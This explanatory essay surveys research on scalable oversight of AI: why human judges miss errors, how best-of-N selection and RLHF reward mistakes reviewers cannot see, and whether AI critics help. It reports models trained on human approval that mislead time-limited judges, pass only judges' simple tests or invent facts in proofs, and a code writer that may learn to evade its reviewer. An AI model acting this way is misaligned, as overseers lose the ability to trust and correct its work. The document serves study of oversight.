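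Later developers used both writing and ranking. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta collected new comparisons and new SFT data in every round of training. Annotators compared answers from two different models, which might differ in skills such as programming. Meta kept the pairs in which annotators had rated one answer better or significantly better, and discarded those whose answers were too similar. Discarding close pairs makes sense because Llama 2's reward models had predicted close decisions poorly.

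Wang and colleagues likewise combined comparisons with written feedback and edits in 2025. Replacing some human judges with AI would save money, since at Lambert's 2026 prices a human comparison costs at least 100 times as much as an AI judgement. The leading AI companies publish little about how they now divide their budgets for human work, so it is hard to say how much of that work is still comparison.

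Reinforcement learning remained central for models that reason at length before answering. Swamy and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, nobody has to rank the model's attempts, but somebody has to supply the problem, the answer or the tests. When people supply these, they are again writing the standard before the model answers.

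## How human judgement fails as tasks get harder

Training on human judgements can teach a model the judges' mistakes. How much damage this does depends on how many wrong answers the judges receive and how often they approve them.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose a share p of a model's answers is correct, and a judge accepts correct answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. Then

share of accepted answers that are correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

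Suppose a judge accepts 90% of sound leaflet summaries and 20% of those that omit a warning. If half the summaries are sound, 82% of the ones the judge accepts are sound. On a harder leaflet, where only one summary in twenty is sound, that figure falls to 19%, even though the judge is no worse at telling them apart. Out of 1,000 summaries, the judge accepts 45 of the 50 sound ones and 190 of the 950 that omit a warning.

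Harder tasks tend to raise f as well, because their wrong answers are more plausible. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". If the same judge accepted half of the wrong answers, approval would be worth even less:

| Share of answers that are correct | Accepted answers that are correct, if f is 20% | The same, if f is 50% |
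|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 97% |
| 50% | 82% | 64% |
| 20% | 53% | 31% |
| 5% | 19% | 9% |

The top row shows that a good model can make a poor judge look reliable. Stronger models raise p on any given task, but people also give them harder tasks. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems in mathematics whose solutions were unpublished. On one, a geometry problem, no system made substantial progress. For such a problem p is zero, so any answer a judge accepted would be wrong.

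### Errors that more judges can't remove

An obvious remedy is to add judges. If two judges make mistakes independently and both must approve, the share of sound summaries they accept falls to 81%, and the share of flawed ones falls to 4%. When one summary in twenty is sound, the share of accepted summaries that are sound rises from 19% to 52%. A third judge raises it to 83%, but the three reject 27% of the sound summaries. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule with AI judges, accepting a proof only if every run of the checker accepts it. More runs catch more flawed proofs but also reject more sound ones.

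A majority vote can be less reliable than a single judge. If each of five judges independently has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle fault, a majority will notice it only 16% of the time, although at least one will notice it 83% of the time.

All these figures assume random errors, such as lapses of attention. Adding judges doesn't help with systematic errors, which most judges make because something about the answer or their shared beliefs misleads them. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task hard to supervise if it lacks clear criteria and people's judgement of it is systematically flawed. A task that only lacks clear criteria can still be easy to supervise. For example, people can easily tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though they can't specify how.

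One example of systematic error is the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted it, so asking more physicists would not have exposed the mistake. They changed their minds only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

Judges who disagree may both be right by their own standards. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of answers. The judges' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Reward models trained on these data favoured one answer about as decisively when people were divided as when they agreed.

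People also don't always notice when someone changes their verdict. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 online annotators choose between two AI answers and then explain their choice. On some trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. The annotators missed 91% of 200 such swaps. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". The experiment had no answer key, so it tests how firmly people hold their preferences rather than how often they are wrong.

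Wu also tested how label errors affect reward models by reversing 30% of the preferences in a dataset. Reversing the clearest 30% left most of the reward signal intact, but reversing the closest 30% nearly destroyed it. Wu expects annotators to be least reliable on these close calls.

### How selecting for approval hides errors

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and a judge keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 10% of a model's leaflet summaries are sound and the judge gives them 8 out of 10. Another 81% have an obvious fault, such as a wrong dose, and get 3. The remaining 9% omit the ibuprofen warning, which makes them shorter and smoother, and the judge, who doesn't notice the omission, gives them 9. As the model writes more summaries, the judge's choice changes:

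| Summaries to choose from | Choice is sound | Choice has an obvious fault | Choice omits the warning | Average score of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 81% | 9% | 4.0 |
| 4 | 26% | 43% | 31% | 6.2 |
| 16 | 19% | 3% | 78% | 8.6 |
| 64 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% | 9.0 |

Choosing from four summaries is much better than taking the first one. With more than four, the score of the chosen summary continues to rise, but the chance that it is sound falls. The judge also becomes more likely to accept a faulty summary. They would miss the fault in 10% of all the model's faulty summaries, but in 96% of the faulty ones chosen from a set of 16, because selection has already removed the errors they can see.

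The result depends on the judge scoring summaries with the omission higher than sound ones. If the judge gave both kinds 8 and broke ties at random, the chance of choosing a sound summary would rise to 53% and stay there. Selection would then be well worth doing, although nearly all the remaining errors would be ones the judge can't see.

RLHF also favours high-scoring answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that, as a result, the mistakes a model still makes after training for human approval tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

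Wu tested best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the answer it scores highest, using reward models trained on partly reversed labels. A model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 requests, and Wu measured quality with a reward model trained on the original labels. When Wu had reversed half the labels at random, which left no information in them, the selected answers were no better than random picks. The faulty reward model's scores for its picks still rose as it chose from more answers, because the highest score in a set tends to rise as the set grows. Developers who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

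### Reading and programming under a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured people's errors before and after a model was trained for human approval. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers checked their verdicts against the answers of three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit.

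In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests in the dataset, an average of 34 per problem.

The researchers trained the reading model with two different reward models, one based on general chat preferences and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, because in a pilot study people had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Judges assessed answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after RLHF:

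| | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Judges approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The right-hand column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise there can't be due to a different mix of questions. Even before RLHF, the reading judges weren't much better than a coin toss.

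The programs resemble the summaries with the hidden omission. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a judge wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, only the trained model's program passed all of the judge's tests, though it passed just 26.8% of the full set and the earlier model's passed 58.3%. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so judges had to rely more on testing.

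Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, dispute that this was ordinary RLHF. In the code for the reading task, they found that the reward model never saw the passage and that the model being trained saw only the beginning. They estimate that the beginning was too short to settle the question in about 88% of cases. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could gain reward only by sounding convincing. When they used full passages, a newer model and revised prompts, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They also found that the code for the programming task cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

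Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's lack of information was deliberate and imitated people who have no time to check a long text. They also said that truncation is common in popular training software. The critics didn't repeat the study with human judges. The critics' findings considerably weaken the claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading, at least on reading tasks, but they don't change how often people accepted the wrong answers they were shown. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the models misled people far less often, which also suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

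### Confident wording

A model doesn't need training to sound convincing. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told several models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, without showing these instructions to the judges. The judges were native English speakers recruited online, and their instructions were to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. They received £0.60 per pair of answers, with median earnings above £13 an hour, which suggests that a pair typically took them under three minutes. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates:

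| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to the judges | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Of the three kinds of answer, the authoritative ones contained the most errors, but the judges reported the fewest in them. Length may explain some of the difference in actual errors, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and to assert less. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their verdicts aren't a perfect standard. But the judges' figures could be right only if the researchers were wrong about most of the errors they found.

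In a related experiment by the same team, a majority vote of about four judges decided whether an answer contained an error, so an error that only one judge noticed was not counted. The team also collected separate scores for overall quality, in which factual errors counted much less than a refusal to answer. A judge may therefore notice a false statement and still prefer the answer that contains it.

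### Answers at expert level

Students who use AI for help with physics are poorly placed to check it, because they are still learning what they would need to know. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design to Support Physics Problem Solving* (2025), two human raters checked an AI system's feedback and found errors in 13 of 64 cases, including wrong concepts and missing terms. Students rated the correctness of the feedback at 4.3 on average when it was correct and 4.0 when it was not. Only nine students were in the second group, so the difference could easily be chance. Only two students mentioned errors in their written comments.

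Experts did better in *EduPanel* (2026), but still missed many errors. They reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately changed some of the ratings. The experts detected 29% of these planted errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% at three and 55% at four, a direct example of f rising as errors become subtler. Even when experts noticed an error, they often didn't make a correction. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, and 17% after seeing a correct AI rating.

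Mathematics has sharper standards, and experts can catch flawed proofs that look entirely convincing. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes a university-level problem that asks for a proof of a partly false theorem about the cheapest way to connect a network. Several models invented facts to prove it. An expert gave one of these proofs no marks, noting both the made-up facts and the false theorem. In another case, an expert rejected a proof of a false theorem because it relied on an untrue claim about polynomials in two variables. A grader who knows that a theorem is false has a great advantage, because every proof of it must contain an error.

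The referees in *First Proof* had a harder job because the problems came from current research. Abouzaid and colleagues brought together about 30 specialists for two days to grade 39 AI solutions, without telling them which system had written each one. Two or three referees examined each solution. They often found that the solutions covered routine steps meticulously but the hardest ones only briefly, citing "standard arguments" or papers that didn't contain the claimed result. One solution to a probability problem relied on a false lemma presented as a consequence of published work. The referees constructed a counterexample, and all three recommended rejection.

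Referees passed at least one AI solution on seven of the ten problems, and one solution impressed them with a new approach. Their verdicts were the standard of correctness, so the exercise can show that experts find subtle errors but not how many they miss.

A larger collection, *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), contains human verdicts on more than 5,000 AI proofs. Graders saw a reference solution where one existed and could decline to judge a proof that was beyond their expertise or too convoluted. They marked fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain. According to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), they judged 43% of the proofs correct, and the human baseline for accuracy was 90.4%. If graders are equally accurate on sound and flawed proofs, about 88% of the proofs they accept will be sound when 43% of the collection is sound. On harder problems, where only 5% of the proofs are sound,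 only about a third of the proofs they accept would be sound at the same accuracy.

Expert grades can also be disputed. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a panel of AI judges disagreed with a human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs. A stronger model regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing either verdict, and its verdict matched the human's on 22 and the AI judges' on 18. This is weak evidence about who was right, since the stronger model is also an AI. Some disputes were about the grading standard rather than the mathematics, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

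Reviewers can be uncertain even when the results are right. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined assessments of ten advances by OpenAI's models and found no confirmed substantive error that still stands in the main results. That finding rests partly on computer-checked proofs. The audit cautions that human reviewers haven't independently reconstructed every informal proof, and it uses one correction to argue that the reviewers' judgements must also remain open to revision.

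### Time, pay and expertise

Most of the judges who did badly were hurried, inexpert or both. The passages in the study by Wen and colleagues averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. The judges had three minutes and used all of them. The people who decided what counted as correct had no time limit, so the study partly measures the difference between hurried and unhurried readers.

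But those unhurried readers read the passage and answered the question themselves, rather than checking a model's argument. Their success suggests that people could do the task, but not that they would have resisted a persuasive argument for the wrong answer. It also means that verifying an answer reliably may have required most of the work of producing it.

Carelessness is a less likely explanation. Wen and colleagues paid the reading judges $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and the programmers up to $9 for a correct one. The programmers made more mistakes on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, judges rated an answer to the wrong question below the other answer over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were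 paying attention.

Clearer instructions may help. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had to look for particular errors before giving an overall score gave those errors more weight in the score. The researchers themselves found several times as many factual errors as the online judges did, but they also had different expertise, took different care and probably spent different amounts of time, so we can't tell which of these mattered most. Wen and colleagues didn't vary their judges' skill or time limits either.

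Evidence from *First Proof* suggests that specialists with ample time can judge very difficult work far better than people with three minutes can judge a story. But such judgement is slow. Thirty referees working for two days produced roughly 80 to 120 reports, or half a day or more per report. At that pace, a single mathematician would need about a century to judge one answer for each of the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data.

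## Whether AI-written critiques help people find flaws

The specialists in *First Proof* spent half a day or more on each report, but most overseers have only minutes. Leike proposes giving overseers an AI critic for harder tasks, because confirming a flaw, such as a missing ibuprofen warning, should be easier than finding it.

### Critiques that a person can check

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes some tasks where a program can check every critique. One is adding six-digit numbers. Given 505,579 + 900,050, a model might answer 1,505,629. A valid critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. To check this, a person adds 5 and 9 in that column, gets 14, and sees that the two zeros in the column to the right can't produce a carry. Without the critique, they would have to redo the whole sum, which is as much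 work as answering the question.

In 3-SAT, where the goal is to make every clause in a list true, a valid critique identifies a clause that fails. In the earlier example, setting all four variables to true violates "not A, or not C, or not D". A person shown the failing clause needs to check only three values, even if the list has a thousand clauses.

One such critique can prove an answer wrong, but no single critique can prove it right. Saunders and colleagues describe the method with an analogy from complexity theory, in which an answer is good if

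no critique exists that a person would confirm after checking it.

People can apply this rule only with a critic that finds such a critique whenever one exists. In theory, a perfect critic would let them judge answers to problems believed to be harder than any in NP. Real critics miss flaws, and people sometimes confirm critiques that are wrong.

### Fifty per cent more flaws

The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, the model was asked to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. Its answer was a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, since the king turns out to be a character from Minecraft.

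OpenAI's contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about more than 2,000 passages. They also wrote critiques of summaries, about 15,000 of which went into the training data. The researchers fine-tuned one model on all of this, so the same model wrote summaries and criticised them. It learned to criticise by imitating the contractors' critiques, although its own critiques were meant to help people judge.

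In the experiment, contractors listed as many flaws as they could find in a summary. Some saw up to eight critiques written by the model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. With this help they found about 50% more flaws, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. In an earlier trial with similar results, contractors found 1.31 flaws per summary with eight critiques and 0.74 without, taking 6.3 minutes on average in both cases. Most of the additional flaws were minor, though contractors also found more serious ones.

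People who see eight suggested flaws may accept some that aren't real. To test this, contractors wrote deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the flaw they had planted. They later checked what other contractors had found:

| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
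| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The critiques helped people find real flaws without making their reports much less accurate. But even with the critiques, people missed the planted flaw more than half the time. The instructions told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so the critiques may have helped partly by pointing out flaws they had missed by skimming. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike similarly suggested that the contractors may not have been very careful. He also suggested that models that aren't very smart may still be good at noticing random flaws.

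Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily make people better at comparing answers, which is what RLHF usually requires. Saunders and colleagues had first tried using critiques to help contractors compare answers, and judged the contractors' choices against the combined verdicts of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while the model's critiques produced a small one that could have been due to chance.

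### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't state

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without giving a person a good reason to reject it. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities on the same scale:

- Generation (G) is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
- Discrimination (D) is the average quality when the model writes N answers and selects the one it considers least likely to contain a flaw.
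- Critique (C) is the average quality when the model writes N answers with a critique of each, a person judges how valid and severe the critiques are, and the answer with the least damaging critique wins.

The main results used N = 2. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting any problem right and answers each one twice. Both answers are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time. The choice matters only in the remaining 48% of cases, so if q is the chance of choosing correctly in those cases,

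accuracy = 36% + 48% × q.

| Measure | How the answer is chosen | q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | At random | 50% | 60% |
| D | By the model's own score | 85% | 77% |
| C | By a person who checks the model's critiques | 70% | 70% |

In this example, D exceeds C by seven percentage points. On some pairs, the model's score correctly marks one answer as worse, but its critiques don't lead the person to reject that answer. The model has detected a sign of a flaw that its critiques don't explain. If overseers relied on the critiques to train the model, they could reward answers that the model itself scores as flawed.

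Saunders and colleagues found that on summaries and 3-SAT, models were better at telling whether an answer was flawed than at writing critiques that showed people the flaws. The reverse was true on addition and a set of reading questions. On summaries, more capable models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap between the two abilities stayed about the same. Leike thought the gap was surprisingly small, but worried that it didn't shrink with model size.

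The measures are only a rough guide to a model's knowledge. A model might recognise the writing style of a contractor who often makes mistakes and predict a flaw on that basis, which would raise D even if it hadn't detected any particular flaw. C benefits from human checking, because the model can suggest flaws it is uncertain about and a person can discard the wrong ones. This may explain why C was higher on addition.

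### CriticGPT and planted bugs

Two years later, OpenAI tested critiques on code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained with RLHF to criticise ChatGPT's answers. In one example, ChatGPT had written a program that should only open files in a directory called "/safedir", but the program just checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name would also pass, which a programmer can confirm by thinking of "/safedir2". It also criticised the program for not being able to write to files, although nobody had asked for that feature.

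To produce training data, contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They were supposed to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code.

Contractors found this ranking much easier when they knew where the bug was. On ordinary faulty code without a description of the bug, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and critics trained without planted bugs did far worse. This is some evidence that people can't easily judge critiques. The contractors judged more consistently when they already knew what a good critique should contain, but an overseer checking a new answer doesn't know that.

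McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience. The contractors could run the code and took about 50 minutes per review. On code with planted bugs, CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than the contractors did, and evaluators preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. On code with natural bugs, evaluators preferred its critiques 63% of the time.

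Neither set of bugs represents all the mistakes that overseers need to find. Contractors had already caught the natural bugs during normal work, so this set excludes those that people tend to miss. The planted bugs were harder to spot, but people had invented them, and CriticGPT had trained on similar ones. It learned to leave many types of error out of its critiques if they were rarer among the planted bugs.

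CriticGPT also reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more of these false or trivial ones. The researchers controlled the balance by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would have required a separate round of RLHF for each.

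Contractors could also start from CriticGPT's comments and edit them. They often deleted comments but less often added their own. The resulting reviews were more complete than those contractors wrote alone, and had fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT's. But they were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and its critiques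 may have wrongly persuaded some people. But they suggest that a critic can at least direct people to answers worth checking again.

The results were worse on difficult programming problems with an answer key. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly help them. The researchers had to sample many programs to get correct solutions to problems this hard. They suspect the critic had too little computing power by comparison to spot the bugs in the incorrect ones. If so, a critic may need far more computing power when a model has selected its answer from many attempts.

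In the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues also trained separate models to say whether code contained a planted bug. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still found the bug about 54% of the time. A discriminator's score therefore doesn't capture everything a model can notice, so a small difference between discrimination and critique doesn't prove that the model has stated every flaw it could find.

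### AI reviewers at work

Professional programmers normally review each other's code, so researchers can study AI critics in ordinary use. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 short programs and recruited 29 developers. Some developers worked alone, and others started from a review by GPT-4. GPT-4 missed the error in a program that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

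The GPT-4 reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as developers who worked alone. They reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They kept 89% of the AI's findings on average and tended to focus on the lines it had mentioned. Across 24 reviews in each group, developers with AI reviews commented on 371 different lines of code, while developers without them commented on 484. The AI reviews may therefore have distracted developers from problems they would otherwise have found.

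Tufano and colleagues also wrote reviews that named every planted problem, then told developers that the reviews were AI-generated. These developers generally kept all the comments, so they found about twice as many planted problems as developers working alone. But they didn't save any time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

The researchers suggest showing developers the AI's review only after they have written their own. Developers may not like this. In a trial at the company WirelessCar, described in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers generally preferred seeing the AI's review first to asking the AI questions when they wanted help.

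OpenAI later built a reviewer into Codex, its coding system. It can search a whole code base and run programs, which CriticGPT couldn't. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, estimate the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a real bug saves 30 minutes later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm does additional harm equivalent to losing ten minutes. A comment with an 80% chance of being correct then has an expected benefit of 17 minutes, while one with a 20% chance has an expected loss of seven minutes. The break-even point is 37.5%. Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many. Automated checks used during training can be oversensitive,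 however, since no person has to read every complaint.

At OpenAI, 52.7% of the reviewer's comments led the programmer to change the code. Other AI reviewers seem to do worse. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those suggested by people. Earlier research cited in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) found that about 60–70% of AI comments remained unresolved. It also found that comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were short, included code or had been requested by a developer. These rates don't directly measure accuracy, because developers may ignore a correct but trivial comment or follow a wrong one.

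AI critics also haven't removed the bottleneck in human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that using AI for review wasn't associated with less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code. This may be partly because the most overloaded teams are the most likely to try it.

### Critiques of critiques

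If people can't tell whether a critique is correct, an AI could criticise the critique too. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that the task gets easier with each further level of critique. They compare this to managers who evaluate their subordinates' assessments instead of going through every detail themselves.

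They tested the idea with 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered a question directly. Others saw two answers with their reasoning, explained what was right or wrong with them, and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants saw two of these critiques as well as the original answers. The last column of the table shows a majority vote among first-level critiques, using roughly as much human effort as one critique of critiques:

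| Accuracy | Direct answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service test | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at each level, and participants usually took slightly less time. But people at higher levels could also draw on more of other people's work. Critiques of critiques raised accuracy by at most four percentage points over the vote, or fewer than three questions out of 64, so the additional level itself may help only a little.

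When AI models wrote the answers and critiques, people's accuracy didn't keep rising with each level of critique. On difficult mathematics questions, people got 43.8% right on their own, 68.8% with answers from the larger of two models, 70.3% when they also saw its critiques, and 65.6% when its critiques of those critiques were added. In three of the four combinations of model and subject, accuracy was lower with critiques of critiques than without them. These differences amount to only a few questions, so they don't show that additional levels do harm, but they give little support to the claim that judging keeps getting easier.

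Independent checks on criticism may still be useful. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) propose that a reviewer's objection to a scientific paper shouldn't influence the decision until someone else has checked the evidence for it. An AI critic's objections could go through a similar check, though it adds little if the critic and the checker share a blind spot.

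### False alarms, silence and flaws without a location

Suppose a critic finds the flaw in 60% of flawed summaries, says nothing about the rest, and invents a flaw in 20% of sound ones. What its report is worth depends on how many summaries are flawed:

| Share of summaries that are flawed | Criticised summaries that are flawed | Uncriticised summaries that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 3% |
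| 50% | 75% | 33% |

When few summaries are flawed, most of the overseer's work is refuting false critiques. This is quick if the critique places a warning on page four, but slower if it places the warning somewhere in the leaflet. In code, a false claim can be much harder to refute than a true one is to confirm. One test may confirm that a program crashes when a list is empty, but to refute that claim, a programmer may have to show that no other part of the program ever produces an empty list.

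A critic can also be right to reject an answer but give the wrong reason. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tests Claude 5.5 models on plausible but faulty changes to code and separately scores whether a rejection names the actual defect. The stated reason matters because a human judge who checks it and finds it false may then approve the faulty code.

People may need an AI to check an AI-written critique. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Several were impressed that the AI had examined the papers' code, which one thought a human reviewer wouldn't have opened. Another scientist checked some critiques with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. This may be a sensible way to save time, but it makes the scientist's verdict depend partly on a second AI being right.

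A critic's silence is weak evidence that an answer is sound when many answers are flawed, as in the table's second row, where a third of the uncriticised summaries have a flaw. It is even weaker if the critic tends to miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the answer. Codex uses the same underlying model as writer and reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a review that finds no problems as a guarantee. They watch for signs that the writer has learned to avoid the reviewer's checks, but say there is no clean way to measure this directly.

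Some flaws are also hard to point to. McAleese and colleagues note that a real bug can be spread across many lines of a program, a case they didn't investigate. Saunders and colleagues say that judging a critique of a plan to solve climate change may require answering difficult economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the climate. Even a leaflet summary can have a flaw like this if it includes every warning but mentions internal bleeding so casually that a patient ignores it. A critic can state the problem in one sentence, but to confirm it the overseer has to reread the whole summary and judge how a worried patient would understand it.

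## Whether assisted judges do better than trusting the model

The critique experiments mostly compared people who had an AI's help with people who didn't. That comparison leaves out the simpler option of always accepting the model's answer. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that in many studies people did better with AI advice because the AI was more accurate than they were. Those people could have improved just by following the advice every time, so it is unclear what their own judgment added. An assisted judge adds something only by doing better than both the unaided person and the model alone.

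Suppose a model chooses between two possible answers and is right on a share p of questions. A judge who reviews its choices corrects a share c of the wrong ones, but also spoils a share s of the right ones by switching to the other answer. The judge does better than the model if

(1 − p) × c > p × s.

A model that is right 75% of the time gives three right answers for every wrong one. To do better than the model, a judge must therefore correct a share of the wrong answers (c) that is more than three times the share of right answers they spoil (s). A judge who spoils 5% of the right answers must correct more than 15% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same judge must correct more than 95% of the wrong ones. A judge with the same skill can therefore improve on a weak model's answers but make a strong model's answers worse.

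A judge who accepts every answer is as accurate as the model, but those verdicts are useless for training because they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A judge who is less accurate than the model overall may still catch some of its errors, so both overall accuracy and the share of errors caught matter.

### Models between novices and experts

To run this test, researchers need questions that the judges can't answer but somebody else can. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching", which uses a model that is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a second group, the experts. The first group tries to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts check the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model trained on a lot of research and a lot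 of misinformation.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers, and participants could only chat with the model. One set of questions came from exams in specialised subjects. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question.

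| Correct answers | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who used the model passed the test on both tasks. On the stories, they asked the model for quotations and looked them up. On the exam questions, they learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. Some asked about each option separately, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself.

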